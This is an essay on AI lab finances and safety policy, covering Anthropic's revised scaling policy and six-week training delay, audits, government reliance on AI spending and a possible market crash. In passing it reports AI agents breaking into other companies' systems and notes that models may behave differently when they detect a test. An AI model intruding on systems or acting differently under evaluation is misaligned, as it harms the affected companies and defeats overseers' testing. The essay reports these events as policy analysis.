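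The change in February 2026 was much bigger. Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its models outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this promise with published safety goals, which Anthropic grades itself against, and risk reports every three to six months. The policy kept a narrower commitment to delay development if Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

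The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the original promise. A pause would have cost its investors much less then. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the cost caused the change. Anthropic's stated reason, given in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), would apply equally to a lab under no financial pressure, because its rivals would also carry on while it paused.

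Anthropic had plenty of money both when it weakened its promise in February and when it delayed training in November, so a shortage of cash can't explain the first decision. The second is consistent with the idea that richer labs can afford to be more careful, though many other things had changed in those nine months.

### What restraint has cost

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work, on top of the dozens it had already moved.

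By a rough calculation, releasing the new model six weeks late would cost about $1.9 billion in sales, assuming the model would have raised revenue by 20% from an annual pace of $81 billion. That is a little over 1% of the money Anthropic had available in September. Losing customers permanently to a faster rival could cost far more.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). This suggests that a lab can delay a release for a few weeks without frightening its shareholders, but it doesn't show that investors reward caution. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, and some investors may have believed them. The delay may also be the one that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus, in which case it wasn't really news.

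Anthropic has lost business over other decisions too. In February it refused to allow the government unrestricted lawful use of its models, because that could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Its Pentagon contract was small, but Anthropic has warned that the dispute could also put off other customers. It was clearly willing to lose some money over its principles in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause.

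In August, Anthropic said it had no plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). This is weaker evidence of restraint, because the model might have been too expensive to offer and Anthropic wasn't slowing development broadly. A model can also be unavailable without its developer having chosen to be careful. In June, the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

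OpenAI too has delayed a model, saying in July 2025 that it needed more time for safety tests on one whose weights anyone would be able to download. It released the model in August. The direct cost of the delay was small because OpenAI was going to give the model away.

Critics think even Anthropic's delay was far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. A lab can pay for a six-week delay from its savings, but a delay of several years would be much harder to fund for a lab that owes about $70 billion for compute in the next year alone.

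### Customers, courts and trustees

Large customers give labs a commercial reason to be careful. Rijo reported that by September, Anthropic had about 250 customers that had each spent over $10 million in the previous year. A bank that relies on a model to write software will probably leave if the model leaks its data or deletes its files. But customers mainly punish failures that affect them, and a bank has little reason to check whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon.

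Lawsuits can also change a lab's behaviour. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company in August 2025. Lawsuits are less useful against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed everything the lab owns.

Insurers could also press labs to be careful, but Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover the worst harms. A lab that can't buy insurance won't face an insurer's inspections.

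A good reputation helps labs recruit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in copying the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story, but it is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and can easily change jobs. A lab's reputation can also suffer. Several well-known safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Such criticism may have contributed to the delay Amodei announced less than two weeks later.

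Anthropic's legal structure gives it some protection from shareholder pressure. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors can't speed up development just by voting for it.

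Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that these duties might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. There was little sign of that in November, when the shares opened 34% above their offer price.

The structure protects Anthropic much less from its own leaders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he doubts the trust works as a safety body. The founders also own shares, and they may sincerely believe the world is safer if Anthropic stays ahead, so the trust might have to stop people who think they are serving its mission.

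### Making it affordable to wait

A protected safety budget would stop a lab from cutting safety work whenever money got tight. For example, a lab that spends $70 billion a year on compute could reserve 5% of that, or $3.5 billion, for safety research and testing, and let executives reduce the share only with the approval of independent directors. Without such a rule, a lab can easily break its promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that year that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

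Even safety researchers with a large budget may be unable to stop a release. A lab could make stopping easier by keeping a cash reserve for delays. Three months of Anthropic's compute payments would come to about $17 billion, which it could easily set aside now but might struggle to find after a bad year. Labs could also ask for contracts that let them postpone some payments, or rent their spare compute to others, while they fix a safety problem, though suppliers would charge for this. Lenders could agree not to interfere with safety spending if a company broke its loan conditions.

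More disclosure could help outsiders notice when a lab is under financial pressure. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus about the risks to people other than investors. The second prospectus would be more useful if it also showed how much time and compute the lab had spent testing each model, because readers could then see whether testing shrank as bills grew.

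Outside auditors could check those figures and the models themselves. Amodei has called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside the labs. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord encourages other companies to do something similar. But an auditor who depends on a lab for its fees may hesitate to delay an important release.

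Changing who pays can fix much of that problem. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 factories that had to hire pollution auditors. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI labs could pay into a similar fund. Rechecking an AI model would be harder than rechecking a factory's emissions, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and auditors would need enough time and access to look for that.

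## Does an economy's dependence on AI spending weaken safety rules?

Governments could make outside testing compulsory, so that it no longer depended on a lab's goodwill or savings. But they may hesitate to regulate companies that their economies depend on. The argument runs like this:

1. Growth and household savings depend on AI spending.
2. Officials believe strict safety rules would reduce that spending.
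3. They therefore adopt weaker rules than they otherwise would.

US officials have cited growth as an argument against strict rules, but it may not be their main reason. Federal oversight has increased during 2026 even as AI spending set new records.

### What officials believe about growth

David Sacks, Trump's main AI adviser until March 2026, has made the argument most openly. In November 2025 he wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards", Asianet Newsable reported. In May 2026 he said AI accounted for 75% of first-quarter growth and compared stopping AI progress to halting the US economy, according to Fortune (2026).

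His 75% is probably too high. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found that AI capex adds much less to GDP than most published estimates suggest. Estimates differ partly because of imports, since money spent on foreign chips doesn't raise US output. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* also counts extra spending by people whose shares have risen. It puts the combined effect at over a percentage point of growth, which would be close to half of the 2.3% the IMF expects this year.

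Debt gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent a further reason to want growth. He told a G20 meeting that growth was the world's only way out of debt, a claim that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. ‘Grow’ Its Way Out of Debt?* examines. With US public debt at about 120% of GDP, an extra half percentage point of growth would reduce that ratio by about 0.6 points a year.

There is less support for the belief that safety rules would reduce spending. When Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, he said "big investment" was coming but would be impossible if companies needed approval from 50 states. The four broad state laws then in existence fell far short of that. They included limits on collecting personal data and demands for more transparency, according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). California's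 law on advanced models took effect in January 2026, and by the third quarter the four largest builders were spending 84% more than a year earlier, so disclosure rules are evidently compatible with a boom. A rule that let officials block a release might hold spending back, but there are hardly any such rules to study.

### The reasons officials gave

| Decision | How investment or growth came up | Other stated reasons | Result for advanced models |
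| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California veto, September 2024 | The governor stressed the state's leading AI companies and innovation | The bill covered only the largest models | No new law that year |
| California law, September 2025 | The governor said the industry would keep thriving | Public safety and trust | Companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| EU proposal, November 2025 | Competitiveness and lower costs | Technical standards were late | Main duties unchanged |
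| US order, December 2025 | Trump called AI investment a growth engine | China, conflicting state laws, "ideological bias" | Pressure on states not to regulate |
| New York law, December 2025 | Not a main reason | A common standard with California | Similar to California's law |

The US order fits the argument best, but only partly. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Trump warning that state overregulation threatened a "Major Growth 'Engine'". The order itself, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), puts much more weight on the race with foreign adversaries and mentions "trillions of dollars of investments" only as a result of Trump's earlier deregulation.

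The order directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some broadband money from states that keep them. It also asks Trump's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state rules, but the draft must not override state laws on data-centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Those laws can stop AI spending most directly, so they would have been an obvious target if the main aim had been to protect that spending. Trump may have spared them because overriding local control of data centres would have been very unpopular.

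Congress has been less willing to loosen AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though AI investment was already supporting economic growth.

California regulated AI more as its dependence on AI spending grew, but the law it adopted was much weaker than one its governor had rejected. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. A year later, when AI spending had risen sharply and the state's budget relied heavily on taxes from technology shares, he signed a law that fines companies up to $1 million for each violation but doesn't let officials block a dangerous model.

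The New York legislature's bill would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that ban, and signed it about a week after Trump's order. Both governors accepted rules that cost the industry little. The dependence argument would predict this, but ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result.

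The European Union is a useful comparison because its economy depends much less on building data centres. The European Commission still proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It wanted to save companies money and said the technical standards they needed weren't ready. So a government can loosen rules because it hopes for investment it doesn't yet have. The delay didn't cover the Act's main duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so it is weak evidence about rules for catastrophic risks.

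### Oversight during a boom

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) on September 29, 2026, when AI spending was at a record high. OpenAI and Anthropic had already reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page pact calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

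The companies have since agreed to deadlines, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, with no penalties for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

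This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which a government that depends on AI spending avoids oversight altogether. But auditing costs little compared with what companies are investing. If each company spent $100 million a year on it, the total would be less than 0.1% of the $800 billion that Moody's expects the largest builders to invest this year. Trump also repeated his support for rapid data-centre expansion on the day he signed. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the US is sticking to self-regulation. The task force's purpose is also mixed, since officials reportedly want it to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

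The Accord therefore fits the narrower claim that governments that depend on AI spending accept oversight as long as it doesn't slow that spending. A real test would come if an auditor found a serious problem just before a profitable release and the White House had to decide whether to insist on a delay.

Other federal actions are harder to reconcile even with the narrower claim. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, which directly threatened the lab's revenue. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that a bipartisan House draft would require twice-yearly audits of four leading labs. Both drafts would also override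 state laws, so their overall effect on safety would depend on how strictly federal officials used the new powers.

Economic worries can also lead officials to want more oversight. Warnings that advanced models could help attackers disrupt US payment systems helped draw Bessent into AI policy, as Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. An economy that relies on AI companies has more to lose from an accident as well as from a slowdown.

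### California sues one of its largest companies

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents acted without proper safeguards. The suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes Bonta as writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety". No court has ruled on the claims yet.

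California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, so it probably depends on AI more than any other state. That dependence didn't prevent the lawsuit, but it may have mattered a year earlier, when Bonta agreed not to oppose OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. He listed OpenAI's promise to stay in California among the concessions he had won, alongside commitments on safety.

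The attorney general is elected separately from the governor and doesn't have to balance the state's budget. Dependence on AI spending may therefore restrain governors and treasury officials more than prosecutors. A lawsuit over past harm is also less of a threat to that spending than a rule that applies to every new model.

### China, ideology, money and voters

Competition with China would lead to many of the same policies. Bessent described AI as "pass/fail versus China" at the signing of Trump's order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. Sacks said in January that 1,200 different state laws could make the US lose the AI race. But three days before signing the order, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some of its advanced chips to China. An administration that cared only about staying ahead would probably have blocked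 these sales, although supporters argue that selling the chips keeps Chinese companies reliant on US technology.

The timing favors ideology as an explanation for Trump's position on AI rules. He revoked President Biden's main AI order in January 2025, after a year in which the five hyperscalers spent about a third of what analysts expect for 2026. Fear of losing the current boom can't explain a position he took before most of the boom happened, though it might have made him more determined to maintain that position.

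AI executives and investors also give a lot of money to political groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state rules and whose backers include Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side of the debate. These sums are small for the industry. By the earlier rough estimate, a six-week delay to one Anthropic model would cost about $1.9 billion in sales, 15 times what Leading the Future raised. So companies would have good reason to spend this money even if the wider economy didn't depend on them.

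Public opinion pushes towards stricter rules. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September found that 73% worried that companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. In mid-September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for calls to slow down (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). Public opinion could explain why he signed an accord two weeks later, five weeks before the midterms. Sacks responded to such polls by saying that AI may be unpopular "but economic growth is" popular.

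All these pressures probably matter, and most of them push policy in the same direction, so officials' speeches can't show which matters most. Cases where the pressures conflict would provide better evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it |
| --- | --- |
| Dependence on AI spending | Officials block costly rules but accept cheap ones, and resist more as AI's share of growth rises |
| Competition with China | Officials accept strict rules once China adopts similar ones |
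| Ideology | Officials oppose even cheap rules, whatever happens to AI spending |
| Campaign money | Politicians from the same party and similar districts vote differently depending on who funds them |
| Public opinion | Rules tighten after accidents and before elections, then loosen |

Comparing politicians' votes would need care, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Researchers could look for politicians whose votes changed after a donation, or after a large data centre opened in their district. Internal documents would be better evidence than votes. If they showed that officials had estimated how much investment a safety rule would deter and then weakened the rule, that would be much stronger evidence than a speech about growth.

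Federal oversight has so far increased along with AI spending, which is the opposite of what one would expect if economic dependence on that spending simply weakened safety rules. But several alarming incidents also happened in 2026, and the government might have responded to them with binding rules if there had been no boom.

### Would a mandated slowdown cause a crash?

When Sacks warned about halting the economy, he treated all limits on AI as the same. A government could restrict building data centres, training new models or releasing them, and these restrictions would have very different financial effects.

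A ban on new construction would cut spending most directly, though not immediately. Suppose every data centre takes two years to build, with spending spread evenly over that time, and the government bans new projects for one year. Builders would finish the sites already under way, so spending would be 25% below normal in the first year, 50% in the second and 25% in the third. If normal spending were $800 billion a year and half went on imports, the ban would lower US GDP by about 0.3%, 0.6% and 0.3% in those three years.

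That alone wouldn't cause a recession. The research firm Capital Economics thinks an AI pullback would probably only slow US growth, as long as demand for AI services stays firm, partly because projects have long timelines, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Yglesias (2026) adds in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere. For instance, an electrician could wire houses instead of data centres, though finding the new work might take time.

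A ban on training more powerful models would leave the data centres open, but they might earn less. If, for illustration, training used 40% of AI compute and companies switched all of it to running existing models, the compute available for running models would rise by two-thirds. Customers might use much of the extra supply while compute is scarce, but rents would still probably fall, which would hurt developers and anyone who had lent against chips. A ban lasting several years could also make builders cancel orders, because they are building partly to serve models that labs haven't trained yet.

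Short limits on release would probably do the least damage, because labs would keep earning money from their existing models. Each lab would also lose less revenue if the delay applied to all US labs than if it waited alone, because its US rivals couldn't take its customers. In the earlier example of five firms competing for a fixed prize, each firm's expected gain tripled when they all halved their spending. Real labs could still lose customers to foreign competitors that didn't have to wait.

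The greater danger is that any of these limits could lead investors to value AI companies less. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute calculates that a $10 trillion loss of wealth, roughly 14% of the value of US shares, would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. He thinks an otherwise healthy economy would probably avoid a recession. His calculation assumes that people spend two cents less for each dollar they lose. At The Economist's estimate of 3.5 cents, the cut would be $350 billion, or 1.1% of GDP. Together with the effect of the construction ban in its worst year, the total would be about 1.7% of GDP, enough to cancel most of a normal year's growth.

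A sudden and indefinite halt to construction, training and release could therefore cause a recession, especially if it left labs unable to pay their rent. A few months of compulsory testing before each release almost certainly wouldn't. Between those extremes, a government could reduce the damage by announcing limits early and exempting sites already under construction. If the BIS researchers are right that firms are building too much, a limit on new sites might even make a later crash smaller, because lenders would have fewer bad loans.

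## Would a crash make AI safer or more dangerous?

A crash would probably slow AI development, though by less than the fall in spending might suggest. It would disrupt any work that lost its funding, including work that makes AI safer, whereas a government that wanted to slow AI could choose which work to restrict. If a major lab failed, dangerous models could also end up with people who are less careful with them.

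| Likely effect on | Share prices fall, building continues | New construction stops | A major lab fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of progress | Little change at first | Slows gradually | Could speed up at a surviving lab |
| Competition | Labs that need new money fall behind | Labs with the most compute gain | Fewer and larger labs |
| Safety staff | Outside groups lose donations | They compete with customers for scarce compute | Many change employer or leave |
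| Government control | Little change | Large sites become easier to track | Courts and security officials influence who buys |

### The argument for a breathing space

The campaigner Remmelt Ellen argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that people who want limits on AI should plan for a crash. He says AI companies would have less political influence afterwards, and he would rather campaign while they are weak than after they have built autonomous AI. One reader objected that the post didn't say what anyone should do with the opportunity. Timing is also a problem, because Ellen saw OpenAI's $300 billion valuation as a sign that the bubble was in its late stage, and that valuation has since nearly tripled.

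In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong also expects a crash to leave more time to prepare. His reasoning depends on why the crash happens. If investors leave because language models have stopped improving, very powerful AI was already further away than people thought, and the crash only reveals this. If they leave because interest rates rise, the models are as capable as before and researchers can keep improving them.

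A crash caused by stalled progress looks less likely now. The independent evaluator METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### How much progress needs new hardware?

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better methods of building and training models account for most of the recent gains in capability. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

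Labs can make a model much more capable without improving the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did almost equally well at that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise tasks and earn rewards for success, can produce such gains. Kaplan warns that limiting only the first stage could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may create new safety problems. Labs that could no longer afford huge first-stage runs after a crash might also rely more on it.

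A formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives a rough estimate of how a construction halt would affect software progress in AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses it to model that progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes the work of AI systems. If a lab's research labour and research compute both doubled in a year, its progress would be twice as fast. If the lab expected this but only labour doubled, progress would be 46% faster than before and 27% slower than expected. The real slowdown would probably be larger, because the AI systems counted as labour also need chips to run on.

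How much larger depends on what caused the recent acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of it to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share drops below half after accounting for Anthropic's extra research compute. If so, a halt would be more effective. Outsiders will struggle to settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

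Better algorithms also depend partly on better hardware. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods barely help small training runs but help large ones a lot. Better data may be less sensitive to a halt. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. However, the paper tested only small runs, with at most 10¹⁹ operations.

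Compute would probably keep growing for a while after a crash. Builders might finish sites already under way, and owners could put newer chips in existing data centers. If each year's chips did 30% more work per watt, and the owner could still afford them, a data center that replaced a fifth of its chips every year would eventually increase its compute by about 30% a year without using more power. A commenter on Armstrong's post guessed that a burst bubble might leave the largest models of 2031 with a third of the compute they would otherwise have. At the growth rate the commenter expected, that would delay them by only about a year.

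### What happened in 2022, and in China

Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that same year, and safety work suffered more than AI progress did. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX that November ended a charitable fund that had committed about $160 million to causes including AI safety. Early in 2023, Microsoft disbanded an AI ethics team as part of 10,000 job cuts while it was adding AI to its search engine, though it kept a separate office for responsible AI.

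Chinese AI stocks have had a similar fall this year. The STAR50, an index of Chinese AI and chip companies, lost 40%, or about $480 billion, in less than four months, according to The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026). *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) points out that Chinese AI models were gaining world market share at the same time. But technology companies will probably find it harder to raise money by selling shares, which may affect their models later.

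Anthropic could cope with a fall like that for some time. About $79 billion of the $81 billion from its November share sale went to the company itself, before fees (Anthropic (2026)), and it keeps that money whatever happens to the share price. A lab that still had to raise money would be in a much worse position and might risk rushing a release.

### Cheap chips

If construction stopped because demand had fallen, or if a large lab failed, data-centre owners would have to find new customers for their existing chips, and rents would probably drop. If rents halved, a company that cut its compute budget by 40% could still rent 20% more compute than before. The biggest labs would benefit least, because they have long contracts at the old prices. Newcomers, universities, safety researchers and criminals would benefit more.

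Kaplan's figure lets us estimate how cheap a powerful model could become. Suppose an H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, does 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours, or three months on 32,000 chips. The run would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, or $35 million at 50 cents. A newcomer would also need good data, many experiments, and methods that the leading labs keep secret, so the real cost would be much higher.

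This weakens plans to control AI by monitoring the largest data centres. backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored sites could soon be dangerous, or may be already. The forum writer Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. A crash would make monitoring harder if bankrupt owners sold their chips to hundreds of small buyers, but easier if a few hyperscalers bought them all.

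### Who would get a failed lab?

A lab that couldn't pay its bills would probably keep running in bankruptcy, as Baker expects of any AI company with a useful business. But its staff, chips and models could end up in different places.

If a lab failed, its staff could leave within days. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to all its employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. A few months later, Microsoft hired most of the staff of another lab, Inflection, without buying it. Safety researchers might find it harder to stay together, because a company that already has a safety team may not want a second one.

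Most of the chips belong to cloud companies, developers and SPVs, which would rent them to whoever could pay, most likely the surviving labs. Suppose one of two identical labs fails. If the survivor takes over all of the failed lab's research compute and hires half its researchers, Greenblatt's formula implies that the survivor's progress speeds up by about 70%. A failure could therefore bring forward the most advanced models even if the industry as a whole did less research. But a survivor with a long lead would have less reason to hurry.

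A bankrupt lab's most worrying assets would be its models, because they are easy to copy. The lab would have to keep paying for strong security while its creditors wanted to save money and its security staff were looking for other jobs. No leading lab has gone bankrupt, but other companies have done so while holding sensitive assets.

| Company and year of bankruptcy | Sensitive asset | What happened |
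| --- | --- | --- |
| Toysmart, 2000 | Customer data, including children's, that it had promised never to share | After regulators sued, a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the data destroyed |
| Global Crossing, 2002 | International communications cables | A Hong Kong bidder withdrew over US security concerns, and a Singaporean state-owned firm bought control after signing a security agreement |
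| A123 Systems, 2012 | Advanced batteries, some for the military | A Chinese-owned company bought most of the business, and a US company bought the military part |
| 23andMe, 2025 | Genetic data from about 15 million customers | A nonprofit led by its co-founder paid $305 million and agreed to keep its privacy policies |

Protections mostly survived where regulators or courts could enforce them. The US government can block a foreign buyer on security grounds, and bankruptcy law provides for an ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data it promised to keep private. Neither would do much to stop a careless American buyer from dropping a lab's promise to test its models. California's law would require a large developer to publish a safety plan, but the new owner could write a weaker one.

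Independent oversight could disappear too. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors because it holds a special class of shares, which a court could cancel along with the company's other shares. A buyer might also stop publishing the figures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

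A lab could prepare by putting a year's security costs in a trust that its lenders couldn't touch, and by agreeing with the government in advance on acceptable buyers. If a model were too dangerous to sell, the Toysmart case suggests that the government could, as a last resort, pay the creditors to have it deleted.

### Safety money that depends on AI shares

AI labs pay for a lot of safety research, and charities and governments fund most of the rest. The largest charitable funder has long been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another major donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. There is no reliable total, but most private money for AI safety probably comes from companies or people whose wealth depends at least partly on technology shares. Government bodies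 such as the UK's AI Security Institute are less exposed to a crash, though a recession could shrink their budgets.

Anthropic's share sale could greatly increase this dependence. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the sale price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Tens of billions could go to effective altruism (Dina, 2026, *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*). This movement, which is still recovering from the collapse of FTX, tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has long supported AI safety.

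Even a severe crash would leave a lot of this money. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80%, about as much as the Nasdaq index fell after the dot-com boom, the founders' pledge would still be worth $22 billion. If 2% of that went to AI safety, that would be almost $450 million.

Timing is a bigger problem, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Suppose a safety group spends $10 million a year and gets 60% of it from donors who give a fixed share of their AI wealth. If that wealth fell by 80%, the group's income would drop to $5.2 million, and it might have to lay off researchers long before the shares recovered. Groups can protect themselves by asking donors to sell early and by keeping a year or two of spending in cash.

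Some donors hold AI shares so that they will have more to give if AI advances quickly and safety work becomes more urgent. This makes sense as long as share prices rise with the danger, but it works badly if prices crash while models keep improving. It also gives donors a financial reason not to support a long pause.

### Public trust and foreign rivals

Anton Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash would damage AI policy more than AI progress. Experts have won officials' attention largely by being right that AI would improve quickly. After a crash, opponents could dismiss their warnings as hype, and populists could more easily push through badly designed rules. Leicht advises experts to keep a low profile until interest returns. Armstrong also expects safety research to lose funders and status, but he suggests drawing attention to harm that AI already does and working more closely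 with AI ethics researchers.

Both essays predate this year's incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. The case for safety rules now rests on events as well as forecasts, so it should survive a crash better than the essays suggested. Armstrong's advice to point to existing harm is also easier to follow now.

A crash would make many people angry with AI companies, but their anger might not lead to rules about dangerous models. After the crash of 1929, the accounting scandals of 2001–2002 and the banking crisis of 2008, Congress passed laws mainly about securities, company accounts and banks. An AI crash could produce rules about leases and guarantees. Jobs might also get more attention than safety. Tech Times UK's *Even If the AI Bubble Bursts, Workers Could Still Lose Their Jobs* (2026) reports that a crash could cause layoffs while making automation cheaper.

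A US crash might also help countries that rely less on private investors. Moody's forecasts imply that US spending in 2026 will be almost six times China's. If US spending halved and China's stayed the same, it would be less than three times China's. US officials might then resist safety rules even more strongly, for fear of losing the lead. But a closer race could also make both governments more interested in an agreement, since neither could expect an easy win.

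China's government can tell state banks to keep lending to AI companies, but it can't prevent every loss. Shares in the robot maker Unitree have halved since August, even though state-backed funds had invested in it. If the US crash happened because customers wanted less AI than expected, Chinese companies would have trouble finding customers too.
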